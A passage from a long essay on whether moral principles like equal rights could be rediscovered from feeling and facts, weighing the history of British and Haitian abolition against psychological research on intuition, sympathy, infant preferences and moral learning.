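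Freed people went on providing such evidence after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes how former slaves in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States often preferred to grow their own food and spend time with their families instead of working long hours on plantations. Many whites called this laziness, though they admired the same independence in white farmers. By insisting on their independence, freed people won more freedom than many white abolitionists had planned for them.

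### Objections to Anderson

The 2015 paper draws a general lesson from one country, where slavery ended in a civil war. Anderson has also written about Britain and the Caribbean, so her evidence is wider than that. But resistance cannot be the only way groups gain protection. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and limited children's hours in textile mills in 1833, although cattle could not organise resistance and the children had organised very little.

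Britain also fits Anderson's account less well than America does. Tam points out in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that white Britons founded the antislavery societies, signed most of the petitions and gave up sugar, while the slaves were an ocean away. Slaves had always rebelled, so their resistance alone cannot explain why Parliament acted when it did. Tam also denies that power had blinded the British public, and argues that most people already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. Anderson's main British example is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who saw no harm in his work at the time and condemned it in a pamphlet in 1788. But he may have changed his mind before the campaign began and found the courage to say so only after it started.

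Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, raise a more basic objection. Anderson wants to show that abolition was progress without assuming that modern values are right. Her method, summarised in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023), is to judge how people changed their norms, for instance by asking whether they reduced bias and listened to everyone affected. But the Boston judge John Saffin, who defended slavery in 1701, would have asked why anyone should listen to slaves. Blunden and Lane quote Anderson's remark that "the key to moral insight is receptiveness to others in their full humanity". To follow this advice, people must already believe that all human beings have equal moral status, which Anderson's method was not supposed to assume.

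Slaveholders' explanations of escapes show how serious this objection is. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor, described running away as a mental illness of slaves and recommended whipping to prevent it. He had the same evidence as the abolitionists, but an escape counts against slavery only for someone who thinks the fugitive's wishes matter. Anderson may be right that slaveholders would never have applied their principles fairly unless somebody forced them to. But resistance could correct how they applied the idea of equality only if they already had that idea.

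Blunden and Lane defend equal status differently. Rules that cover everyone help large numbers of strangers cooperate, and they work best when people follow them on principle, since nobody can rely on a trader who is honest only when it is profitable. This helps explain why large commercial societies adopt and keep universal rules, but it explains less about slavery. Liverpool's slave merchants cooperated very well with bankers and insurers they had never met, and like the members of Hume's convention, they had no need to extend their rules to the people they were selling.

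### Feeling, fact and principle in the British campaign

Thomas Clarkson, who became the London committee's chief investigator, came to the subject through a 1785 Cambridge University essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He mainly wanted the prize, but he read Benezet's reports on the slave trade and could hardly sleep while writing. After he won, he stopped by the road on his way to London and thought that if his essay was true, somebody ought to put an end to these things. The competition question concerned a principle, Benezet provided facts, and Clarkson's sleeplessness suggests he was also horrified. He was ambitious too, and the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that Clarkson thought this was how he would make his name.

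Clarkson spent years collecting evidence against the slave trade. He questioned sailors in Bristol and Liverpool, and bought handcuffs, thumbscrews and a device for forcing open the mouths of captives who refused to eat. Defenders of the trade said it trained sailors for the navy. Clarkson went through the ships' crew lists and found that about a fifth of the men died, which could persuade even someone who cared nothing about Africans.

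The campaign's most famous picture is a plan of the Liverpool slave ship *Brookes*, with 454 people lying side by side in the hold, as many as the law then allowed. Clarkson wrote that it seemed to make "an instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it". It looks like a technical drawing and states no moral rule. The other well-known image, made by the potter Josiah Wedgwood's firm, shows a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" The man's posture appeals to pity, but his question also implies a principle, that being human is enough to give him a claim on the viewer.

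Parliament received about a hundred petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1792, the latter with some 390,000 names. In 1791 a pamphlet by William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or murder by giving it up for twenty-one months. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people joined the sugar boycott. The historian David Brion Davis writes in The New York Review of Books that 1.5 million people signed petitions in the last months before emancipation. One petition carried the names of 187,000 women, none of whom could vote. Figueroa and Fouka (2023) report in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* that by the 1830s a fifth of Britons over fifteen had signed a petition for abolition.

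The campaigners' demands also grew. They had expected slavery to decline once the trade ended, and when it did not, they asked in 1823 for better treatment and gradual freedom. The next year Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, published *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition*. She argued that slaves had a right to liberty and that withholding it was a crime, whatever the planters might lose. Women's societies took up her demand, and one threatened to stop its donations to the national society, which dropped the word "gradual" in 1830. Planters had helped discredit milder reforms by refusing to cooperate with them. But campaigners moved only by pity could have accepted slavery with better food and fewer whippings, which a right to liberty ruled out. Heyrick had no more contact with slaves than Condorcet did, so distance and privilege do not always distort a principle as Anderson describes.

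### Equiano and Cugoano

Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, both former slaves, belonged to a group of black campaigners in London called the Sons of Africa. In 1783 Equiano told the campaigner Granville Sharp that the crew of the slave ship *Zong* had thrown more than 130 living Africans into the sea, and that the owners were claiming insurance money for them. Lord Mansfield, the judge in the insurance case, said that in law it was the same as if the crew had thrown horses overboard, and nobody stood trial for murder.

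Equiano's autobiography (1789) went through nine editions in his lifetime. By his own account, kidnappers seized him as a child in what is now Nigeria, though a baptismal record and a ship's muster roll give his birthplace as South Carolina. He describes brothers crying as buyers separate them, then asks "nominal Christians" whether they learned this from the God who gave them the golden rule. The scene makes readers pity the brothers, and the rule gives them a reason to think someone has done wrong. Equiano ends the book by arguing that Africans would buy far more British goods if Britain ended the slave trade.

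Cugoano's *Thoughts and Sentiments* (1787) is more of an argument. He wrote that anyone who holds a man without his agreement robs him every day, and that the man has a duty to get away. He demanded an end to slavery itself and proposed sending warships to stop the traders, while the committee was asking only for an end to the trade. Tam notes that this made him an outlier in the movement. His book gives Anderson some support, since a former slave understood the wrong of slavery better than most of the white campaigners did. But he reached his position by applying the abstract principle that nobody may steal a person, with no exception for people who had already been bought.

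### What the petitions can prove

It is hard to know whether any of these arguments changed people's minds. Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that there is no good evidence that moral reasoning directly caused changes such as abolition. To show that Clarkson's facts persuaded a Manchester weaver, a historian would need to know that the weaver learned them and only then turned against slavery. The historian would also have to rule out other causes, such as a new minister who both lent him the pamphlet and expected him to sign a petition. Almost none of the 390,000 people who signed in 1792 left records that would show this.

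Rehren and Blunden challenge the idea that most people reasoned their way to a better view. They accept that reasoning could also work indirectly, if a few people thought the matter out and others followed out of admiration or a wish to fit in. Petitions suit this kind of influence because people who sign out of pity, piety or habit all ask for the same thing. So the campaign needed a demand that people could state, but it did not need every signer to think hard about it or accept a universal right. "Ban the slave trade" is a much narrower demand than "no one may own another person", and many people who supported the first did not yet support the second.

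The behaviour of the slave trade's defenders is better evidence that principles had some influence. d'Anjou and Van Male explain in *The Abominable Traffic* that British defenders appealed mainly to the wealth and power of the empire. They sometimes claimed that the Bible allowed slavery or that Africans were less than human, but they did not sustain these claims in Parliament. They probably expected to lose an argument about justice, whereas slaveholders in the American South thought they could win one. Anderson's claim that principles settled nothing is therefore more convincing for America than for Britain.

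### Economic interest

The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams thought the moral arguments mostly hid economic motives. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that the British Caribbean went into permanent decline after the American colonies broke away. Protective duties kept Caribbean sugar profitable but raised prices for British consumers, while a rising class of industrialists wanted free trade. In his view, Parliament ended slavery because it no longer suited the economy.

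Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was expanding when Parliament banned the trade. Britain led the world in plantation production in 1807, and its navy could have let it take over nearly the whole slave trade. Most historians now side with Drescher, although another article in The New York Review of Books observes that his side has not explained why so many people at the time believed the planters were in decline. Drescher's *Antislavery Debates* (2011) names Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden among the historians who still defend Williams. The cost of enforcing the ban counts against their view, since the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

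Economic interest still influenced who supported abolition. Figueroa and Fouka compared about 9,000 parishes in England and Wales and found that industrialising ones sent more petitions. In 1833, members of Parliament with industrial interests were roughly 27 to 36 percentage points more likely than others to vote against slavery, depending on the other factors considered, while slave owners were about 20 points less likely. Few industrialists had links to slavery, so abolition cost them little. But members' views on free trade did not predict their votes, though they should have if Williams were right.

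Figueroa and Fouka also counted moral words in parliamentary speeches. Industrialists used more words about harm and fairness than other members did, and fewer about loyalty and authority, even when the debate was not about slavery. Figueroa and Fouka call this universalism. Yet the words most typical of industrialists included forms of "cruel", "suffer" and "wretch", while "fair", "justice" and "principle" were rarer in their speeches than in other members'. On this evidence, industrialists hated cruelty more than most members did but did not talk more about rights.

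### Prestige and honour

Brown observes that people can think something wrong for years and do nothing about it. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel and do anyway. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he argues that the American Revolution turned widespread unease about slavery into a political issue. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters. Opposing slavery could then improve a person's or a country's reputation. Quakers also used the cause to strengthen their own identity, and evangelicals hoped it would help them reform the nation's morals. Brown thinks every opponent of slavery except Benezet had another purpose that mattered to them at least as much, but he does not consider them insincere.

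In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that moral arguments alone could not have ended duelling, foot-binding and slavery, because people had known those arguments long before they gave up the practices. He thinks honour also played a part, as the British came to feel that slavery disgraced their country. Industrial towns competed to send the earliest or largest petitions. Workers, who had begun to want respect for themselves, saw that slavery made manual labour look shameful. Tam agrees that the campaigners succeeded by appealing to national honour.

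Davis, reviewing Appiah's book, thinks it underrates moral argument. Hardly anyone protested against slavery for thousands of years, and many people in Britain, France and America first encountered the argument against it in the late eighteenth century, when the first antislavery societies were founded. If Davis is right, action followed argument much sooner than Appiah supposes, and Tam is too quick to assume Britons had long known that slavery was wrong.

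Honour also depends on what people consider honourable. In 1713 the British government thought it a triumph to win the contract to supply slaves to Spain's colonies. Britons cared about national honour as much in 1713 as in 1807, but by 1807 many thought the trade shameful. The desire for honour cannot explain that change by itself. Moral argument probably explains part of it, as do the new religious movements and the new taste for compassion that Davis accuses Appiah of neglecting.

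### Revolts and the Haitian Revolution

In August 1791 slaves in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti, began burning plantations. Many of them said the king of France had granted slaves three free days a week. That winter their leaders offered to send most of the rebels back to work in return for an amnesty and freedom for a few hundred people, and the planters refused. By August 1793 Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, was calling for liberty and equality throughout the colony, and a French commissioner who needed soldiers declared the slaves in the north free. France extended emancipation to all its colonies the next year. When Napoleon sent an army to take back control, the Haitians defeated it. They declared independence in 1804, and their constitution of 1805 abolished slavery for ever.

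The rebels knew better than anyone what slavery was like, but their leaders took about two years to demand freedom for everyone. They did so after the planters had rejected a much smaller demand, and in a colony where French revolutionaries were already talking about the rights of man. They might have reached the principle without hearing that talk, since they had every reason to want it.

The revolt in Saint-Domingue at first made abolition harder in Britain. D'Anjou and Van Male think fear of revolution, there and in Paris, halted the first public campaign. But the 519 petitions of 1792 arrived after news of the revolt, so it had not frightened everyone. Later, Davis notes, Napoleon's decision to restore slavery made it easier for the British to oppose the slave trade during a war with France.

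Revolts in the British colonies had a more direct effect. After Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica refused to work, and some set fire to estates. The rebels killed about fourteen white people, and the authorities executed more than three hundred slaves. The leader, a Baptist deacon called Samuel Sharpe, told a missionary that whites had no more right to enslave black people than black people had to enslave whites. Sharpe acted on an explicit principle, so historians cannot attribute his revolt to resistance rather than principle. Drescher notes that its leaders tried to limit the violence, and that the revolt strengthened the British antislavery movement.

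Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, proposes an economic explanation for the effect of revolts. In Jamaica, slave prices fell after a large revolt, which would have made owners readier to accept compensation. Members of Parliament were more likely to support abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had revolted, and Leon-Ablan estimates that this accounted for 37 to 43 votes. Parliament paid the owners £20 million, about 5% of Britain's annual output, and paid the slaves nothing. The study is a draft, but its explanation is plausible and does not require any owner to have come to think slavery was wrong. However, it does depend on the government offering compensation, which it would hardly have done if campaigners had not made abolition hard to avoid.

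### Whether slavery could have lasted

The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition might well not have happened, and that slavery could still be legal and common today. Forced labour can be useful in modern industry, as it was in Nazi Germany, which made millions of foreigners work. The Netherlands was rich, literate and largely Protestant, but it had no mass movement against slavery and did not free the slaves in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. The podcast 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Brown about this claim, adds that many civilisations kept slaves but only one produced a lasting campaign to ban slavery. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such campaigns, so that if one failed another could succeed.

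This last argument is weaker than it looks, because after 1815 Britain used its navy and diplomats to make other countries give up the slave trade, so nobody can know what they would have done by themselves. The telephone also spread from a single patent, but Elisha Gray filed papers for a similar device on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell, and people would have had telephones without Bell. Likewise, before Britain had banned even the slave trade, Vermont banned adult slavery in its constitution of 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, courts in Massachusetts ended slavery there soon afterwards, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue won their freedom in 1793. Brown himself thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slavery without the American Revolution.

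For most of history, a mass campaign was hardly possible, since few people could read and rulers did not expect petitions from ordinary workers. If we count only the period after these conditions changed, abolition succeeded fairly quickly. The Dutch are a problem for this argument, because they had newspapers, churches and a long tradition of petitioning, and still produced no mass movement. The American states and Saint-Domingue shared books, religious ideas and the language of natural rights with Britain or France, so they are not independent cases and cannot show what a society without that inheritance would have done.

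Some government would probably have abolished slavery even if the London committee had never met, but a worldwide ban was much less certain. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without British pressure. Brazil, the largest importer of slaves, did not pass an effective law against the trade until 1850, after British warships had entered its harbours to seize slave ships. If France had won the Napoleonic Wars, the country best able to put pressure on Brazil would have been ruled by Napoleon, who had restored slavery in French colonies.

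## What psychology shows about feeling, reasoning and teaching

Psychologists can tell living people a story, change one detail and see whether their moral verdict changes, whereas historians cannot find out why a Manchester weaver signed a petition in 1792. Psychologists cannot make anyone forget the principle of equal rights, but they can test parts of the claim that emotions and facts would be enough for people to recover it. Recovery would look fairly easy if people usually reached moral verdicts by reasoning, if they sympathized with strangers without help, or if babies already cared about justice.

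### Judging first and explaining afterwards

*The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) begins with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong, then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, then remember that the siblings used contraception and suffered no emotional damage. Many eventually say they cannot explain why it is wrong but just know that it is, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

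Haidt explains this with the social intuitionist model, in which a quick intuition produces the verdict and reasoning usually starts only when someone asks for a justification. People then argue like a lawyer defending a client, as Marta did when she answered Ruth's question about the passport by bringing up the cost of Lina's flight. Haidt thinks arguments can still be useful, since one person's reasoning can give another person a new intuition, but he claims that people rarely reason their own way to a verdict. He says this describes how people judge, not how they should.

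In 1993 Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most said the acts hurt nobody but usually condemned them anyway. How much watching an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it harmful. But students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of custom or taste, while poorer people in both countries tended to condemn them. Whether people morally condemned what disgusted them seems to have depended partly on class and education.

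The dumbfounding study is less solid than its fame suggests. Haidt and two colleagues interviewed about thirty students in 2000 and never published the results in a journal. Jesse Prinz, in *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response* (2011), reports that 80% of the students condemned the siblings. Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) found that many people do not believe such an affair would be harmless. Once they excluded participants who doubted the story or could cite a norm, almost nobody remained who condemned the siblings without a reason. The philosopher Peter Railton compares the siblings to a couple who play Russian roulette and survive, which does not show that the risk was acceptable. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2017) reproduced dumbfounding, but its frequency varied considerably with how they measured it.

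Researchers have also tried to produce moral judgments by inducing feelings. Prinz cites experiments in which foul smells and disgusting films made people judge unrelated acts more harshly. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined fifty studies of this kind and found a small effect, which shrank to almost nothing when they allowed for unpublished studies that found no effect. Feelings plainly accompany moral judgments, but there is little evidence that disgust from an unrelated source can change them.

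Incest without a victim is also an odd case to compare with slavery, because slavery's opponents had plenty of reasons. Haidt's treatment of factual beliefs is more relevant. Elliot Turiel and colleagues (1991) found that people who condemned abortion usually believed that life begins at conception, and concluded that the belief explained the judgment. Haidt answers that the judgment may come first and produce the belief. Slaveholders' belief that slaves were inferior may have arisen in the same way, as John Woolman suspected when he described how whites came to associate one colour with slavery. If so, giving Marcus accurate facts might not be enough, because owning forty slaves would give him a motive to explain them away.

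### How far sympathy reaches

Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people at an American university five dollars for filling in a survey and then invited them to give some of it to charity. One letter described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and another gave figures about millions of hungry people in Africa. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the figures. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Some participants first read an explanation that people tend to give more to one named person than to a statistic. This made giving more consistent, but only because the average gift to Rokia fell to about $1.36, while gifts to the millions hardly rose.

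The effect has not held up well. Seth Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) reviewed the published experiments and found a very weak average effect, a correlation of 0.05. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the original study online with 1,004 people and found no difference between the letters, so there was no difference for the explanation to reduce. The failed replication weakens the evidence that a face distorts sympathy, but it doesn't show that sympathy responds to how many people are suffering, because people gave about as much to one child as to millions.

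The evidence for bias towards one's own group is stronger. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they belonged to one of two groups, supposedly based on how they had estimated numbers of dots or which of two painters they preferred. The boys then divided money between other boys whom they knew only by number and group. They favoured their own group, and some accepted less money for it to widen its lead over the other group. Daniel Balliet and colleagues (2014) combined 212 results from later experiments on cooperation and found that people modestly favoured their own group overall.

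Mark Levine and colleagues (2005) tried to widen the group that people would help. They asked Manchester United supporters at an English university to write about their team, then sent them across the campus, where a jogger fell and clutched his ankle. Twelve of thirteen helped when he wore a Manchester United shirt, three of ten when he wore a Liverpool shirt, and four of twelve when his shirt was plain. In a second experiment, supporters wrote about what football fans have in common. Seven of ten then helped the Liverpool fan, but only two of nine helped the man in the plain shirt. The samples are tiny, so the exact figures mean little. Still, supporters with the same emotions seem to have helped a rival once they thought of him as a fellow fan, but mostly not a man who showed no sign of being one. The word "person" might work as "fan" did and exclude nobody, but people would need a reason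 to think of others that way when a narrower label is available.

### Arguments that change what people do

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that emotion alone cannot explain why morals change. People today have much the same emotions as people in the late nineteenth century, yet very different views about women's rights and child labour. Contact between groups explains some of this, since people become fond of those they work and trade with. But it cannot explain why people give blood to strangers they will never meet, or how anyone first came to think that sexism was wrong, given that men and women have always lived together. Bloom thinks people also change morals through deliberate persuasion, when someone reaches a new view and puts it into a story or an argument that stirs other people's emotions. He accepts that views influence people through emotion, but asks where the views came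 from.

Bloom complains that psychologists mostly study reactions to dilemmas that someone else has invented. One exception he mentions is Karen Hussar and Paul Harris's research on children aged six to ten who had given up meat although their families ate it. The children usually explained their decision by the animals' suffering. Nobody at home had taught them the rule, so they are among the closest real cases to people who work out a principle from feeling and facts. However, they had learned from other people that vegetarians exist, and they did not generally condemn others for eating meat. They had committed themselves to avoiding meat without concluding that everyone owed this to the animals.

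It is easier to measure whether an argument changes adults' behaviour when the argument is about eating meat than for most moral questions, because canteens record what people buy. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at a Californian university to one of two lessons. Half read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farm animals, and discussed it for fifty minutes. The rest did the same with an article about giving to charity. Singer and Cokelet expected the lesson on meat to change what students bought. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect, because his earlier research had found that professors of ethics behave no better than other professors.

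Schwitzgebel was wrong. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% after the lesson for students taught about meat, and stayed at 52% for the other group. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. But the students had also received a link to a film with footage from factory farms, and vegetarians had led all the discussions about meat. The film or the discussion leaders might have influenced students more than the argument did.

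Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), in which they showed the film to only half of their 730 students and used both vegetarian and meat-eating teachers. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between students who did and did not see the film. Meat's share of larger purchases fell from 51% to 42%, perhaps with a bigger drop after the film, and did not change among 226 students who took none of the courses. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, too few to separate the film's effect from the article's with any confidence.

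Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2020), in which students heard about the climate and health effects of meat. Their meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54% but had nearly returned to the old level by the end of the year. These studies are good evidence that teaching can change conduct a little, at least for some weeks. The students did not have to acquire a new basic value, though. Nearly all of them presumably thought already that it is wrong to cause severe pain for a trivial reason, and they read in the article that their lunch was such a case. Las Casas likewise applied a value he already held when he learned how traders captured Africans.

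### What babies prefer

If a concern for justice were inborn, people who forgot every moral sentence could use that concern to rebuild their morality. The best-known evidence that it is inborn comes from a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. Another shape pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the babies the two shapes that had done the pushing, fourteen of sixteen ten-month-olds and all twelve six-month-olds reached for the one that had helped.

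Heyes (2019) argues in *Is Morality a Gadget?* that psychologists accepted this finding too readily. Five years passed before anyone pointed out that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, so the babies might have preferred the helper only because it appeared with the bouncing. Heyes cites a review in which only 37% of experiments by outside researchers found the preference. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce a related result, in which 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that helped to open a box. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports an experiment, done with detailed advice from Hamlin, in which exactly half of the 32 infants chose the helper.

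ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers, then ran the largest test so far. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 babies in 37 laboratories and could use the results of 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who saw the helping and hindering scenes, 49.34% chose the helper, close to the 50% expected by chance. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, give several possible explanations. Babies may not prefer helpers, the hill scene may be a poor way to detect the preference, or the pandemic may have affected the testing.

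Hamlin and her colleagues have since found some support for the preference using a different scene. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), babies watched puppets online and looked longer at one that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. When a puppet acted out of character in one of five scenes, the babies' preference became unreliable or disappeared. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (Zeng, Gill and Sommerville, 2026) reports that infants between one and two years old expected a character who had protected a victim to share things equally, and expected the same of the victim.

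The evidence for a preference for helpful characters in the first year is therefore mixed, and we would learn little about rights even from a firm result. People can like those who are helpful and still deny others their rights, as slaveholders did. A baby who prefers the puppet that returns the ball may be choosing a good companion, without any idea that the ball's owner was entitled to get it back.

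### An unstated moral grammar

Fluent speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state. The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser think morality works similarly, and that people are born with principles they apply without noticing. If they are right, people who forgot every moral sentence would still have the principles behind some of those sentences.

*On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, by Hauser, Young and Cushman, describes a test in which about 300 people, mostly from English-speaking Western countries, judged pairs of dilemmas that differed in one respect. In 17 of 18 pairs, their answers fitted one of three principles: causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. When the researchers asked for justifications, 80% could name the difference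 between acting and failing to act, 60% could name the difference in physical contact, and only 30% could name the difference between means and side effects.

That last result is the most relevant to universal rights. Many people who would divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one refuse to push a man in front of it to save the same five. Their answers resemble Kant's rule against using anyone merely as a means, though most of them could not have stated such a rule. The general pattern is fairly secure. Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) tested similar dilemmas in 45 countries and found that people everywhere objected more to sacrificing someone by physical force, although the evidence that intention mattered was clear only in Western countries. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had committed misconduct in other research, mostly on monkeys, but the finding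 did not concern these dilemmas.

The Swiss legal philosopher Matthias Mahlmann uses this research to support human rights in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* (2023). He reports Mikhail's view that everyone tacitly understands that assault and killing are wrong, and that torture and genocide involve these same wrongs. Mikhail calls such shared precepts "the seeds of a collective conscience". Mahlmann thinks they are not enough, because rights also distribute freedoms and protect people who have a certain worth. He therefore adds principles of equal treatment, concern for others and respect for every human being.

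Mahlmann also rejects Haidt's view that moral verdicts are emotional reactions. People feel no indignation when a young tree overshadows and kills its parent, because they recognise that a tree is not an agent. Indignation depends on recognising whether something is an agent. People do this quickly and mostly without noticing, but it is not a sensation like cold. The argument convincingly shows that a fast judgment need not be a mere feeling. But Haidt himself calls intuition a kind of cognition, so he and Mahlmann disagree more about which principles everyone shares than about speed and feeling.

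On that question, Mahlmann relies on people's considered judgments, meaning judgments not distorted by interest, passion or factual mistakes. This lets him discount what slaveholders said, just as a linguist ignores a drunk person's slurred sentences. But many people who owned no slaves also thought slavery was normal, and someone has to decide whether their judgment was distorted or simply different. Mahlmann notes that people in past struggles over rights seldom disputed that equals deserve equal treatment. They disputed whether being human or being well born made people equal. Aristotle could have accepted that description. If only the general rule about equals is inborn, then the idea that all humans are equals is not, and that idea is the part of universal rights that the forgetting experiment is about.

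In *Rights and Moral Cognition* (Mahlmann, 2023), Mahlmann writes that basic intuitions about harm are "one thing" and the formulation of an explicit human right "quite another". He thinks getting from one to the other took thousands of years. Even if he is right that the basic intuitions are inborn, the people in the experiment might need just as long to formulate explicit rights.

He also discusses a rival theory that rests on some of the same dilemmas. On this theory, people refuse to push the man because of an automatic emotional alarm, which also produces the idea of rights. The alarm is useful in ordinary life but no more trustworthy than an optical illusion, so people should instead reason slowly about which act does the most good. Some evidence suggests that emotion does affect these judgments. Hauser and colleagues report on six patients with damage to a part of the brain that links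 emotion to decisions. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of throwing one man off a bridge to save five, although they judged less emotional cases normally. This does not show that the patients were right, because feeling no alarm at something, such as a slave auction, does not make someone a better judge of it.

### Learning what to feel

Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, argues that morality is a by-product of abilities that have other uses. He thinks learning morality is more like a pigeon learning to play a toy piano, which it does with a general ability to learn from rewards. A starling, by contrast, copies the songs of many birds with an ability that evolved for learning songs. Finding similar moral rules everywhere would not prove Prinz wrong, because people who face similar problems often find similar solutions. Most cultures also have clothes and weapons,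 for example, and nobody thinks those are inborn.

He also doubts that everyone shares even a rule against harm. Societies have allowed people to harm others for punishment, conquest and fun. A defender can say that the rule holds unless there is an overriding reason, but if any reason will do, the rule only means "avoid harm except when it is all right". This is a strong objection to the idea of an inborn ban on harming people. It is weaker against Hauser and colleagues' finding about means and side effects, because the distinction they found is quite specific and would surprise most of the people who follow it.

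According to Prinz, children acquire values when their parents attach emotions to acts. For example, a father sends his son to his room for hitting, or makes him look at his crying sister. Children also pick up their parents' feelings about the news and the neighbours. Reasoning can extend a value to new cases, as when someone who already hates bigotry realizes that prejudice against gay people is bigotry too. But Prinz thinks reasoning cannot create a basic value. If he is right, people who forgot their principles would keep the matching emotions for the rest of their lives, but they would have no reason to train their children to feel the same way, so the emotions would not outlast that generation.

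Part of Prinz's evidence concerns psychopaths, who feel little guilt or sympathy. James Blair reported in 1995 that they fail to distinguish moral rules, such as the one against hitting people, from mere conventions, such as rules about school uniform. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) told 109 prisoners how many acts on a list were morally wrong and asked them to identify those acts. Prisoners with many psychopathic traits did about as well as the others. They could evidently tell which acts people consider wrong, even if they did not care, so a person can know a moral rule without being moved by it.

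The psychologist Cecilia Heyes distinguishes learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. A girl who grabs toys and finds that nobody will play with her has learned something about other children, and could have done so without any moral tradition. If she sees her mother wince at a cruel joke, she learns from her mother, who may not have meant to teach her. What children learn from others can be passed down and improved over generations, like the West African method of removing the poison from cassava. Someone who had to discover that method alone would probably die first. Heyes has tried to find out whether morality is a cultural product of this kind, and says she has not yet succeeded. She thinks too many psychologists call a behaviour inborn because it appears early, although babies learn very fast.

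Even the tendency to catch another person's distress may be partly learned. Newborns cry when they hear crying, but they cry more at a recording of their own cries than at another newborn's. Heyes suggests they have learned to connect the sound of their own crying with feeling upset. She also describes a 1982 experiment by Basil Englis and colleagues, in which people played a game where a partner's smiles went with their own grimaces. After only sixteen rounds, they tended to grimace at smiles and smile at grimaces.

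One old experiment on facial muscles is weak evidence, but it fits the suggestion by one of Wentworth's readers that much of people's empathy is taught, and it makes the forgetting experiment harder to set up. An overseer gets more work out of field hands when they are afraid, and he may come to find their fear reassuring. "Ordinary human emotions" would then differ between a plantation and a village of equals, even before anyone in either place had stated a principle.

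### The experiment nobody can run

To run the forgetting test directly, psychologists would have to raise a whole community of children with affection and accurate facts, but without any hint of what people owe one another. The carers could not tell a boy to stop hitting, or even look shocked, because children learn from adults' expressions. No parent could decently agree to this, and the children could not consent. The test also requires the children's emotions to be intact, and this upbringing would probably damage them, as severe neglect did in Romanian orphanages. Testing adults would be no easier, because no drug or injury removes one principle and leaves everything else in place. And if equal rights take centuries to rediscover, the experiment would have to continue long after the original researchers died.

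Linguists have sometimes been able to learn from unplanned events. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, pupils who shared no language created a new one within a few years. Nothing comparable has happened with morality, since even those children had grown up in families that praised and scolded them by gesture. Hauser and colleagues observe that nobody has even systematically compared how people learn a first moral system with how they learn a second.

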